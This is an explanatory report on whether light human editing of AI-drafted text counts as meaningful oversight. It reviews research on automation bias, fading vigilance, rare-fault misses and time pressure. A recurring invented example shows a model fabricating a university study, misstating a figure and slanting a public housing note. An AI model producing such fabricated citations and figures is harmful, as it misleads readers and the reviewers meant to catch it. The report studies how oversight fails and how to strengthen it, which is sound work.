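# Human review of AI-drafted text: whether light editing by junior staff is meaningful oversight

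## What it means to review a machine's draft

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write first drafts of news items, clinical notes, court filings and official letters. Organisations that publish or file these drafts often say that a person reviews each one first. This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must see or approve the machine's output before it takes effect. Under either description, the person's work can range from a quick tidy-up to an afternoon spent checking the draft against the source documents.

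In an invented example, a city housing department uses a model to turn a forty-page survey of tenants into a two-page public note. The note reads well but contains five faults. It misspells "tenants" once. It gives the share of households behind on their rent as 41% instead of the survey's 14%. It cites a university study that does not exist. It omits the survey's finding that most arrears began with a late benefit payment. Finally, it opens with the few tenants who had stopped paying on principle, which is accurate but leads readers to see arrears as a kind of defiance. This last fault is one of framing, meaning the selection, emphasis and wording that shape what readers conclude from facts that may all be true.

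A junior colleague with twenty minutes to spare gives the note light editing, which means correcting language, style and obvious slips without checking the content against its sources. The colleague fixes the misspelling and might also catch the 41% if they know the city well enough to find it odd, but nothing on the page marks the figure as wrong. The invented study has an author, a year and a plausible title, so a light edit is likely to change its formatting at most. Nothing in the text shows that a finding is missing. A colleague working on style may well make the opening punchier.

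Substantive review means checking claims, sources, omissions and framing, with the power to change or reject the text. Here, the reviewer looks up the arrears figure in the survey and finds 14%, then searches a library catalogue for the study and doesn't find it. Catching the omission takes more work, because the reviewer has to read the survey while asking what a fair note would have to mention. The framing of the opening is harder still to judge, because no sentence in it is false and two competent reviewers could disagree about how much space the defiant tenants deserve.

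Then the head of housing approves the note. This is accountable sign-off, meaning approval by a named person or body that answers for the text and can refuse to release it. Signing does not itself detect errors. A head of housing who reads only the edited copy sees the same page the junior colleague saw, with the typo corrected, and so has slightly less reason to be suspicious. The signature adds someone who can send the note back and who will have to explain the 41% if it reaches the newspapers. An organisation can easily have sign-off without substantive review, or a careful reviewer whose objections nobody has to heed.

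### Why readers let a machine's errors pass

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists studied it in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, applies the two standard types of error to text. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting something wrong that the machine supplied, as the junior colleague does with the 41%, and an omission error by failing to notice something the machine left out or did not flag, such as the late benefit payments.

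*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the lax monitoring of a machine that usually works, and explains both through attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A junior employee who checks drafts between other duties works under these conditions, but the finding about experts gives little reason to expect senior staff to do much better.

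Reviewing AI-drafted text poses a difficulty that monitoring a cockpit instrument does not, because editors read partly for signs of trouble in the prose. A clumsy sentence often marks a place where the writer did not understand the material, and a sudden change of terms often marks one where the writer joined two sources. A language model's prose sounds equally assured whether or not the facts are right. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain that polish used to be an imperfect signal of competence because it took education and editorial labour, but generative AI can now produce it with almost no effort. In their experiment, 81 participants judged accurate and fabricated summaries. With no other signal, they gave the fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and the accurate texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

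A display of how much evidence supported each text opened a gap of 4.15 points in the right direction, but the researchers had fixed the display so that it was always correct. When they tested the automatic version on 200 model answers, its measure of supporting evidence did no better than chance at picking out the false ones. So readers can use good evidence when they have it, but supplying it is a separate problem. Difficult material seems to make their judgment worse. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds and observed that, as the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed errors through.

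Even a reader who knows the right answer can overlook a plausible wrong one. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people reply "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students forty questions, half of which contained a similar substitution. They warned the students that some questions might be unanswerable and included "can't say" as an option for every question. The students still answered an average of 9.74 of the 20 distorted questions as if they were correct. Some of these errors came from ignorance, since in a separate test students knew the correct name only about 70% of the time, but earlier experiments found the same effect among people who did know. The substitution has to be plausible, and the illusion disappeared when Nixon replaced Noah in the question.

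When a language model makes a mistake, it tends to substitute something plausible, such as a real-sounding author or a percentage in the believable range. Some evidence suggests that such errors are harder to notice when the text is easy to read. Song and Schwarz found that people noticed more Moses-type errors in a hard-to-read font, though *Is less readable liked better?*, which describes the experiment, also cites studies with contrary results.

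### Long checks and rare faults

Attention fades over a long check. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching for occasional brief signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, with a clear drop after the first half hour. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since then, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that Mackworth could reduce or even remove the drop by interrupting the watch or giving feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but call its explanation an open problem. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or just stop looking. The classic tasks used clock hands and flashing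 lights. Editing a stack of forty drafts is more varied work, so the drop may not come after half an hour, but some decline is still very likely.

The rarity of faults affects a review separately from the length of the check. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. The searchers missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. People who seldom find a target tend to stop each search sooner and to need stronger evidence before they call a doubtful item a target.

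Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancers, to the ordinary workload of fourteen radiologists, spread over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of the cases they saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were positive, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible in the images. The researchers concede that the settings also differed in another way, since everyone in the laboratory knew it was a study, but they argue that this should have made people more careful in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

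Applying these experiments to editing is an inference, because none of the participants were reading prose. If it holds, reviewers get worse at catching a model's errors as the model makes fewer of them.

The effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and making them slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, raised detection, and that they also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) got a similar gain by scattering 50 known targets, with feedback, among 250 ordinary searches, and false alarms stayed rare in their first experiment. But the planted targets had to look like the real ones. Airports use a similar method, projecting images of weapons into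 the X-rays of passengers' bags. Editors could plant known faults in drafts. Becker and colleagues' result suggests that planting wrong figures would keep reviewers alert to figures but do little to help them notice a missing finding or a slanted opening.

### Five conditions for meaningful oversight

To have a fair chance of catching the serious faults in the housing note, and of stopping it, a review would need to meet five conditions: competence, access to the sources, time, authority to refuse, and answerability. This report uses these conditions as its working test. The law has its own tests of adequate review, which the report discusses alongside the EU's AI labelling rule.

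Competence means knowing the subject well enough to recognise when a claim is wrong or missing. The Moses experiments show that knowledge alone does not guarantee that a reader will notice an error, although Speckmann and Unkelbach cite work in which expertise weakened the illusion.

Reviewers need access to the documents behind the draft. An AI-written account of them is a poor substitute, and can do harm even when reviewers also have the documents. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools for verifying AI-generated answers and found that people given an AI explanation relied on the AI more, and detected its errors less well, than people given only the source PDF.

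How much time is enough depends on how hard the faults are to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, based on three companies' filings. One compares it with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and takes thirty-four minutes; the other decides after six that it reads well. On a stopwatch the second analyst has saved more time, and the two wrong figures are now somebody else's problem. Lijo models checking as a search. If a fault is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

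s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find such a fault. With κ at five minutes, a 40% chance of detection takes about two and a half minutes, a 90% chance eleven and a half, and 99% twenty-three. The curve assumes that looking can reveal the fault in the first place. For the invented study, twenty-three minutes with the clean copy are worth no more than two.

Authority to refuse means the reviewer can hold the text back without having to win an argument with whoever wants it released on deadline. Junior staff may well meet the first three conditions but lack this authority.

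Answerability means that a known person bears consequences if a bad text goes out. Lijo's model shows why this might change behaviour. Let κ be the minutes needed to check a draft, R the minutes needed to repair a detected fault, and c the minutes lost later to an undetected one. Checking saves time only when the share of faulty drafts exceeds κ/(c − R). With κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600, that threshold is about 0.85%, so a reviewer should check if 5% of drafts are faulty. But the 600 minutes often fall on someone else. If the reviewer loses only 60 of them, the threshold rises to 10%, and at a 5% fault rate checking takes more of the reviewer's time than it saves.

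Answerability has limits. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid participants in their later experiments for right answers and charged them for wrong ones, and the illusion shrank only a little. Consequences can make someone open the survey, but they do little to help that person notice errors. The five conditions also do not all have to be met by one person. One employee can check the draft and another can sign it, provided that the first one's doubts reach the second.

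### How many errors remain

The following numbers are illustrative. A department produces 1,000 drafts, of which 5% contain a serious error, and its reviewer catches 40% of those. The 40% is the detection rate, the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer catches. Fifty drafts start out faulty, the reviewer stops twenty, and thirty go out. If p is the share of drafts with a serious error and d the detection rate, the share still faulty after review is

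p(1 − d) = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

Lijo's rate of escaped defects has the same form. The formula assumes that corrected drafts are sound and that the reviewer introduces no new errors. It also shows that an assurance of human review alone commits no one to much, because "a person reviews every draft" is still true when d is zero.

Real detection rates vary widely and can be far below 40%. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw planted in a paper.

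We also can't assume that the detection rate d stays fixed as the faulty share p falls. If a better model brings the faulty share down to 1%, or ten drafts in the thousand, six would remain at the old detection rate. If reviewers detect faults half as often because faults are rarer, eight remain. That is still a large improvement on thirty, but a smaller one than the model's error rate suggests. Lijo's result is more pessimistic. In the basic version of Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and budgets time sensibly checks less as the drafts improve, so the rate of escaped errors stays the same until the drafts are good enough not to need checking. Lijo also found that misplaced trust lets more errors through, in a test on AI reviewers rather than people. When told that the drafter erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine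 figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

A second reviewer is the obvious remedy. If this one also catches 40% of the faulty drafts that arrive, the thirty become eighteen:

p(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) = 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018.

The multiplication is valid only if the two reviewers' misses are independent, meaning the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. Otherwise d₂ has to be the second reviewer's detection rate on the errors the first missed, which may be much lower. If that rate is 10%, twenty-seven of the thirty faulty drafts remain. If it is zero, all thirty remain, and the department gains nothing by paying for the second review.

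Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, tested whether misses are independent by showing people the same display twice and having them look for a letter T among Ls. Most of the misses were random. On a scale from 0, where a first miss does not predict a second, to 1, where people miss the same targets again, the average was 0.20 for isolated targets and 0.30 for crowded ones. Two reviewers whose misses overlapped that much would leave 20 to 22 faulty drafts instead of 18, which is still a fairly good result. But the experiment had one person look twice, and its targets were clearly visible. In earlier work that Wolfe and colleagues describe, people were more likely to miss faint targets both times. Becker and colleagues report that experiments with two searchers and rare targets have given mixed results.

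In the housing note, how far two reviewers would miss the same errors depends on the type of error. They will probably miss different typos, but if they both work from the clean copy they will both miss the invented study, and so would a third reviewer, because none of them has looked for it in a catalogue.

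## How effort and time affect the checking of AI-extracted figures

Review is simplest when the reviewer only has to compare one number with a table on the same screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 indirect emissions along its value chain, such as those from business travel. The bottom of each screen listed the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

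The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions, imitating mistakes that language models had made with such tables in earlier work. They knew the right answers because experts had already gone through the tables. Participants were randomly assigned to eight groups, which differed in three ways. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it. The first three suggestions were correct for half of the participants and wrong for the rest. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

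Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure. If u is the share of wrong figures that a participant accepted (commission errors) and o the share of correct figures that the participant rejected (false alarms), accuracy is

[4(1 − u) + 3(1 − o)] / 7,

and the detection rate is 1 − u.

People who had to type the right value rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones but raised fewer false alarms, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Given the accuracy formula, this means the false-alarm rate fell by more percentage points than the miss rate rose. When the researchers adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time on the task, the accuracy gap disappeared but the drop in corrections remained. The abstract mentions the missed errors but not the false alarms, which makes the extra step look more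 harmful than it was on these tables.

Typing a number takes a few seconds. Beck and colleagues compare the effect to one familiar to survey researchers, in which respondents learn which answers bring follow-up questions and start avoiding them. People who had to find the right value in the table may also have sometimes discovered that the AI had already given it. That would explain why they raised fewer false alarms, but not why they missed more errors.

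The type of error affected detection far more than typing did. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a confused digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, for another year or scope. They caught 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counts as valid. One table, from BlackBerry, had a correct figure that made sense only to someone who knew the two ways of calculating Scope 2 emissions, and 21% of participants judged it correctly. The housing note's error, 41% in place of 14%, is easy to catch if the reviewer has the survey open at the right page. On the hard tables, participants had the source in front of them but lacked the competence to judge the figures.

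Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one, so the errors don't seem to have slowed them down. In the adjusted analysis, slower participants caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference.

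### Sceptics and enthusiasts

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with more favourable views.

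This part of the study was observational because attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may have made them better checkers. Their advantage also depended on the mix of correct and incorrect figures in the tables. Suspicion is usually justified when four figures in seven are wrong, but if only one draft in twenty had a fault, reviewers would mostly be suspicious of sound drafts. Still, a department that assigns reviewing to whoever championed the drafting tool may well be choosing one of its weaker checkers.

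### One click to approve, ten minutes to reject

Suppose the housing department's software releases a draft at one click, but to reject it the reviewer has to fill in a form, give a reason and find the right figure, which takes ten minutes. The reviewer has a doubt about the arrears figure and puts the chance that it is wrong at q. Rejecting costs r minutes whether or not the doubt is justified. Approving costs almost nothing now, but c minutes later if the figure is wrong. Counting only time, rejecting is worthwhile when

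q > r/c.

As in the earlier example, suppose an undetected error takes up 600 minutes of the department's time, including 60 of the reviewer's, and sending the draft back takes 10 minutes. The department would want the draft sent back if the chance of an error exceeded 10/600, or 1.7%. The reviewer's threshold is 10/60, or about 17%, so a reviewer who thinks a figure has a one in ten chance of being wrong will reasonably let it through.

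The numbers are illustrative. The extra work in Beck and colleagues' experiment took far less than ten minutes and produced what they call a weak tendency. A larger burden would probably produce a larger effect, but this study isn't enough to estimate its size.

Their remedy is to have one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags. If flagging takes the reviewer one minute and a colleague does the repair, the reviewer's threshold falls to 1/60, or 1.7%, the same as the department's. The department could also make approval take more work, for example by having the reviewer enter the survey page where each figure appears. The reviewer would then have to look at the source, but an extra minute on each of 1,000 drafts adds up to almost seventeen hours. Without a change of this kind, the department will struggle to interpret its unedited rate, the share of drafts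 it releases unchanged, because good drafts and a tedious rejection form would both raise it.

### Working against the clock

Beck and colleagues did not put participants under time pressure, but Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) did in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Their participants solved logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying written rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 online participants worked for twenty minutes, some with on-screen timers that recommended a minute per puzzle. One group had no AI, one saw its advice together with the puzzle, one had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, and a fourth got a random mixture.

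| Arrangement | Timer | Average score (0 to 1) | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 0.66 | 86 | n/a |
| No AI | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | n/a |
| AI's advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| AI's advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timer raised the share of poor advice they followed, which includes second-best medicines as well as wrong ones, from 41% to 59%. Their average score barely changed, because copying an adviser that is usually right is a reasonable way to save time. An organisation that tracked only average quality and speed would conclude that the timer did no harm.

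An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no reliable increase. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer, and after working with the timer, people stayed fast without it. If office work is similar, a reviewer who learns the job in a rush may keep the same pace in a quiet week.

Studies in pathology point the same way, with smaller effects. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured how closely people's estimates followed an AI's, on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Over 560 assessments, the average was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, while people's confidence stayed the same. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports a significant rise in reliance under time pressure, and argues that time pressure made the errors people adopted from the AI more severe. But automation bias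 was not the main bias in that study, and the AI's help seems to have offset some of the harm that time pressure does to unaided judgement.

Time pressure does not always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice, and usually relied on it less when they had less time to reconsider. Anchoring, the influence of a first figure or draft on later judgement, may explain why time pressure increases reliance in some cases and reduces it in others. People in a hurry have less time to move away from their starting point, which may be their own answer or, as is normal when reviewing an AI draft, the AI's.

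### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Under the timer, people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice followed 44% of the poor advice, compared with 59% for those who saw it straight away. They took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and their scores were not reliably better. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, however, participants who relied heavily on the AI scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The others gained little from answering first.

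Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this arrangement and two others that also force people to think. In one, people waited thirty seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the other they saw it only if they clicked for it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8%. With the designs that forced people to think, those figures were 48% and 27%.

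That is a large improvement, but people working on the same meals with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, they made almost no difference (57% against 56%). The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result supports slowing people down in general but doesn't show that answering first is the best way to do it.

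People somewhat disliked being slowed down, although the evidence for this is weaker than later summaries suggest. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that users rated the most effective designs lowest. Buçinca and colleagues draw the same conclusion in their abstract, and they found that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But when they compared designs that slowed people down with those that did not, only perceived complexity differed significantly, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) and trust (3.72 against 3.91) were slightly lower for the slower designs, but these differences could be due to chance. A department could probably tolerate this level of dissatisfaction.

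The extra time needed may depend on the work. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, some participants read X-rays alongside the AI's findings and others made an initial diagnosis before seeing them. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the two groups did not differ in the time they took, but experts who diagnosed first may have paid less attention to the AI's advice, including good advice.

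To apply this to a single figure, the software can hide the AI's number until the reviewer has found one in the source. Applying it to a whole draft is harder, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* treats the effectiveness of such designs for AI-generated text as an open question. A reviewer can't write a separate two-page note for every note the model produces without losing most of the time the model saves. In a quicker version, which none of these experiments tested, the reviewer might skim the survey before opening the draft and list the three or four findings that any fair summary would need. That list might include the late benefit payments.

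### Asking an AI for the answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School studied what happens when people consult a chatbot while still working something out. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three studies, with 1,372 participants in all, used seven short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could use or ignore a version of ChatGPT shown beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a brief explanation.

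In the first study, 359 people took part through a university laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This figure is widely quoted, but it exaggerates the chatbot's influence. It counts only people who asked, some of them presumably because they were stuck, and many would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway, since people without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. Accuracy is a better measure of the damage. It fell to 31.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong, and rose to 71.0% where it was set to be right. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

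The second study, with 485 people, gave some of them thirty seconds per puzzle. They got fewer puzzles right than people with unlimited time (38.9% against 51.9%), but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Data from all three studies suggest that people in a hurry kept most of their doubts about wrong answers but often lacked the time to find the right ones. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer and then found the right one dropped by about 12 points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%.

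In Shaw and Nave's third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at judging the chatbot, not just more suspicious of it. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which went only to the top tenth of participants and came without feedback, had no such effect. Shaw and Nave's study can't separate the effects of pay and feedback because it combined them in a single condition, but feedback probably accounts for much of the improvement. Like Beck and colleagues' participants, a reviewer who never hears about missed errors is working without feedback.

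These people were answering questions and could ask a machine for help, whereas a reviewer is given a finished draft and told to look for faults. That instruction should make the reviewer more alert. But the puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, while a light editor who has only the draft cannot work out the arrears figure by thinking harder. The 79.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many errors a reviewer would miss. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

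### Paid participants and office staff

Most of the people in these experiments did small tasks online for a few dollars. Some hardly tried or did not understand the task. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because they kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Beck and colleagues think their participants made a real effort, since they often spent longer on each screen than expected and some wrote in to say that they enjoyed the work. Shaw and Nave saw the pattern in their first study among people in private cubicles at a laboratory, which makes it harder to attribute to the online setting.

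Staff differ in expertise and in how much they stand to lose. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners described putting extra effort into verifying AI output because they would have to answer for it. One said that AI had made the job harder because the results needed checking "line by line, I'm accountable for it". Interviews can show how much effort people feel they make, but not how many errors they catch. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts behaved much like online participants, but they don't know whether that holds under time pressure. An experiment with experienced teachers examines expertise more closely.

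The online participants may resemble junior staff doing light editing more closely than they first appear to. A new employee checking an emissions table probably knows no more about Scope 2 than they did, and would miss the same errors. The employee would also see far fewer errors than the four in seven that Beck and colleagues planted, and so would have much more time to get into the habit of clicking "correct".

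## Whether experienced teachers correct an AI's wrong marks

Teachers judge student work every week, so they should be better at reviewing an AI's marks than people recruited online. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 practising teachers in Greece with an average of about twenty years' experience. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, already given an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10, and entered the mark they thought it deserved.

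The researchers randomly told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an algorithmic grading system had. They also randomly varied how many of the answer's five parts were right, and a list beside the work showed which ones. Teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject, by counting the correct parts and doubling the number. The 5 was three points too harsh when four parts were right (a fair mark of 8) and three points too lenient when one was right (a fair mark of 2).

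The main measure was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|.

Suppose the work deserves an 8 and the AI gives it a 5. A teacher who leaves the 5 alone has a gap of 3, one who raises it to 6.5 has a gap of 1.5, and one who gives an 8 has no gap. A teacher who gives a 9 has a gap of 1, the same as one who gives a 7.

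When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap between the teachers' mark and the fair one was 1.386 points under the colleague's label and 1.586 under the AI label, a raw difference of 0.2 points or 14%. The widely reported figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, and puts the difference at 0.302 points. The AI label therefore lowered the mark of a student who deserved an 8 by about a third of a point at most. Teachers who believed that a colleague had given the 5 still ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark, so most of the shortfall would have occurred without mention of AI. Anchoring is the obvious explanation for that shortfall, but the experiment can't confirm it because every group saw a 5 before marking the work.

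When the 5 was too lenient, the average gap was 1.94 under the colleague's label and 1.82 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows for an effect as large as the one on harsh marks, although a combined analysis found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh. Teachers corrected lenient marks about equally under both labels, but less fully than they corrected harsh ones, so Dolan (2026) is wrong to write, in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that they returned the inflated score to its fair level. Some of this leniency may have been deliberate, and a teacher who gave a 4 to work worth a 2 may still have read the list properly. In their comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and a girl who would be married off at twelve if she had to repeat a year.

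The average gap also doesn't show how many teachers failed to correct the mark. A gap of 1.5 could mean that half of them left the 5 alone and half gave an 8, or that they all noticed the error but raised the mark only to 6.5.

### Why the harsh marks survived

After marking, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasoning behind the mark. The researchers' explanation, as Megalokonomou puts it in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares total more than 100% because the researchers estimated each separately, and teachers who rated one quality highly tended to rate the others highly too.

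This explanation is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Teachers gave the ratings after marking, so a teacher who had let the 5 stand had a reason to describe its source as capable. The explanation also conflicts with another result in the paper. If harsh AI marks survived because teachers thought the AI more able, teachers would have to rate it above the colleague, but Goulas and colleagues report that they rated it as less able in both the harsh and the lenient versions, with a smaller difference in the harsh one. The researchers call the analysis suggestive, and settling the matter would take an experiment that varied the AI's apparent competence.

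Megalokonomou told Dolan that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant", whereas Beck and colleagues found that sceptical participants caught more errors. The two findings may not conflict, because the teachers' low average opinion of AI does not show whether the most distrustful teachers did better or worse than the rest. The results for subgroups are closer to Beck and colleagues' finding. The AI label made a clear difference among teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly, and little or none among the others. It also mattered more for teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those in the humanities. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because the margins of error overlap. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

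The conclusion that harshness matters would be stronger if readers could see that the researchers had planned to test it. The public registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes 600 participants in two groups, one for each label, and does not mention harsh and lenient marks. Part of the registration is private and may include a plan to compare them.

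The task also differed from most reviewing. Each teacher marked one piece of work in a survey that typically took seven minutes, in return for a 50-cent donation to charity, and no student received the mark. Because the list showed the right answer clearly, the experiment measured how willing teachers were to overrule an error they could see. Reviewers of an AI's draft first have to find the error, which may make them rely more on the draft or think harder themselves. A registered follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), will test whether context and explanations help teachers tell an AI's good marks from its bad ones.

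### Radiologists from novice to expert

The Greek experiment included only teachers, so it offers no comparison with novices. The best-known comparison of novices and experienced professionals comes from radiology and predates the current generation of AI systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. A supposed AI suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

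| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the novices but still got over half of the cases wrong. They had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). A hospital that audited only the cases its AI got right would miss the benefit of using senior radiologists.

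The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because users would soon stop trusting a real system that was wrong on 30% of cases. The very experienced group also had only five people. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 cases the experts would have got right on their own.

Errors on selected cases do not mean that radiologists should work without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with more than 100,000 women in the Swedish screening programme. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

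Later studies compared the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read twenty brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked a healthy vessel as a possible aneurysm. The three novices said they were certain there was no aneurysm at the marked place in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The three very experienced readers said so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

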